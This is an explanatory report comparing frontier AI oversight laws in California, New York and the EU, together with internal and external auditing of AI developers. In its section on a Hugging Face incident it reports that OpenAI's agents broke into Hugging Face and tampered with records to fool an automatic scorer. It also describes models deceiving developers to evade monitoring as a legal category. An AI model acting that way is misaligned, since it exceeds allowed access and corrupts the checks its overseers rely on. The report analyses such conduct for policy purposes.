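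Boeing's experience illustrates the risk of relying on a company's own employees to check its work. The US aviation regulator let Boeing staff certify aircraft parts on its behalf, and by the time of the 737 MAX the company was certifying 96 per cent of them itself. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, 39 per cent of respondents in internal surveys reported undue pressure and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The employees were certifiers, but like internal auditors they depended on the company whose work they were checking.

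Gomez and colleagues think a permanent internal head who can bring in outside specialists offers the most flexibility. The outsiders would then see part of the evidence, but the company would decide which part unless the board or a regulator did.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The main duties on large developers are as follows.

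| Subject | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal governance | The same framework duty | Allocate responsibility for managing risk and for assurance to the board |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal deployment | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Also send summaries every three months | Plan for the risks and report on them to the regulator |
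| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation and an anonymous internal channel | No dedicated section | Tell staff about the company's protection policy and do not retaliate |

**California.** *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines large frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must follow their own frameworks and may not make materially false statements about doing so. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by making fewer or vaguer promises.

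The whistleblower rules protect staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. The company must update an anonymous whistleblower every month and normally inform its directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that retaliation for a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

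**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the three-monthly summaries on internal use, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the 72-hour deadline.

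New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those rules could eventually supply some of the detail missing from both statutes. A provision published by the New York State Senate requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, which would help an assessor work out who gains from a fast release. The act's list of sections includes none on whistleblowers, so staff would have to rely on the state's general labour law.

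Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The usefulness of these audits will depend heavily on the access auditors get. Checking whether a company followed its framework requires roughly AAL-2, because an AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on what the company says. The delay until 2028 gives auditors time to hire and train people.

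The European Union's code makes a company's board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about risk management, which an internal audit department could provide. It also calls for independent outside evaluation if the company can find qualified assessors. It gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the shortest deadline for any incident. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code by January 2026, but they still have to comply with the AI Act. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could use fines to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

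### Attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, little more than a week before New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to strike it down.

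California's SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, and New York had opened registration for developers. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a new federal statute could still end these duties. If Congress replaced them with weaker ones, outsiders would lose information they have only just begun to receive.

### Testing the laws on the Hugging Face incident

California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception happens outside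 a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Lawyers could argue about that last category. The agents tampered with records, but the outside investigators found that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer. The alarm of 27 June is even less likely to have qualified, since nobody had yet connected it with serious harm. The law therefore leaves out many near misses. The 15 days start when an incident is discovered, so a company that is slow to recognise one gets more time.

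The summaries on internal use could reveal more, but they may arrive late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If summaries are due every three months, staff could use a model for six weeks before it appears in one. Maheshwari and colleagues propose requiring a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

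Most of this information goes to officials. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents, and California exempts the reports from its public-records law. New York has a similar exemption, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The public will get anonymised totals every year, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, but these won't show whether the incidents were concentrated at one company.

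The laws make published documents more useful. In California, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which should end unannounced material changes. The framework must also address ten listed subjects, including internal deployment and governance. If it omits one, an assessor can treat the omission as a possible violation instead of guessing what it means. Companies must explain their redactions where they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

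The statutes don't require a developer to publish who may halt a run, how often managers reject such requests, or what happened to the people who made them. California's list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or outside research groups, so the three researchers OpenAI dismissed could not rely on it to protect their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, even if those conversations were about safety. An AAL-2 auditor could investigate all these matters by reading decision records and interviewing staff.

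### Paperwork and false comfort

Critics of auditing have plenty of evidence that it can become an empty formality. Auditors failed to prevent the scandals at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. After Enron, the United States created a body to inspect auditors, and its inspectors have repeatedly found them following checklists in ways that could miss wider problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that the public often expects them to guarantee that there is no fraud.

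A weak audit does harm when people treat it as a strong one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 per cent of well-run companies pass an audit and 70 per cent of badly run ones do too. A pass then raises a 50 per cent chance that a company is well run to only 58 per cent. If a tougher audit passed just 20 per cent of badly run companies, a pass would raise it to 83 per cent. A customer who mistook the weaker audit for the tougher one would put the chance at 83 per cent when it should be 58.

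*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

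The Gujarat experiment supports the critics' view of audits that companies buy for themselves, but it also shows that different incentives can make audits work. Illinois could apply this lesson by preventing developers from choosing their own auditors.

The comparison has limits, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again but can't rerun a manager's decision to ignore an alarm. But auditors can test how a company responds to a new alarm. Security firms do something similar when they attack a client's computers with its permission. With the board's agreement, an auditor could set off a realistic alarm at two in the morning, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long it takes to reach somebody who can stop the run.
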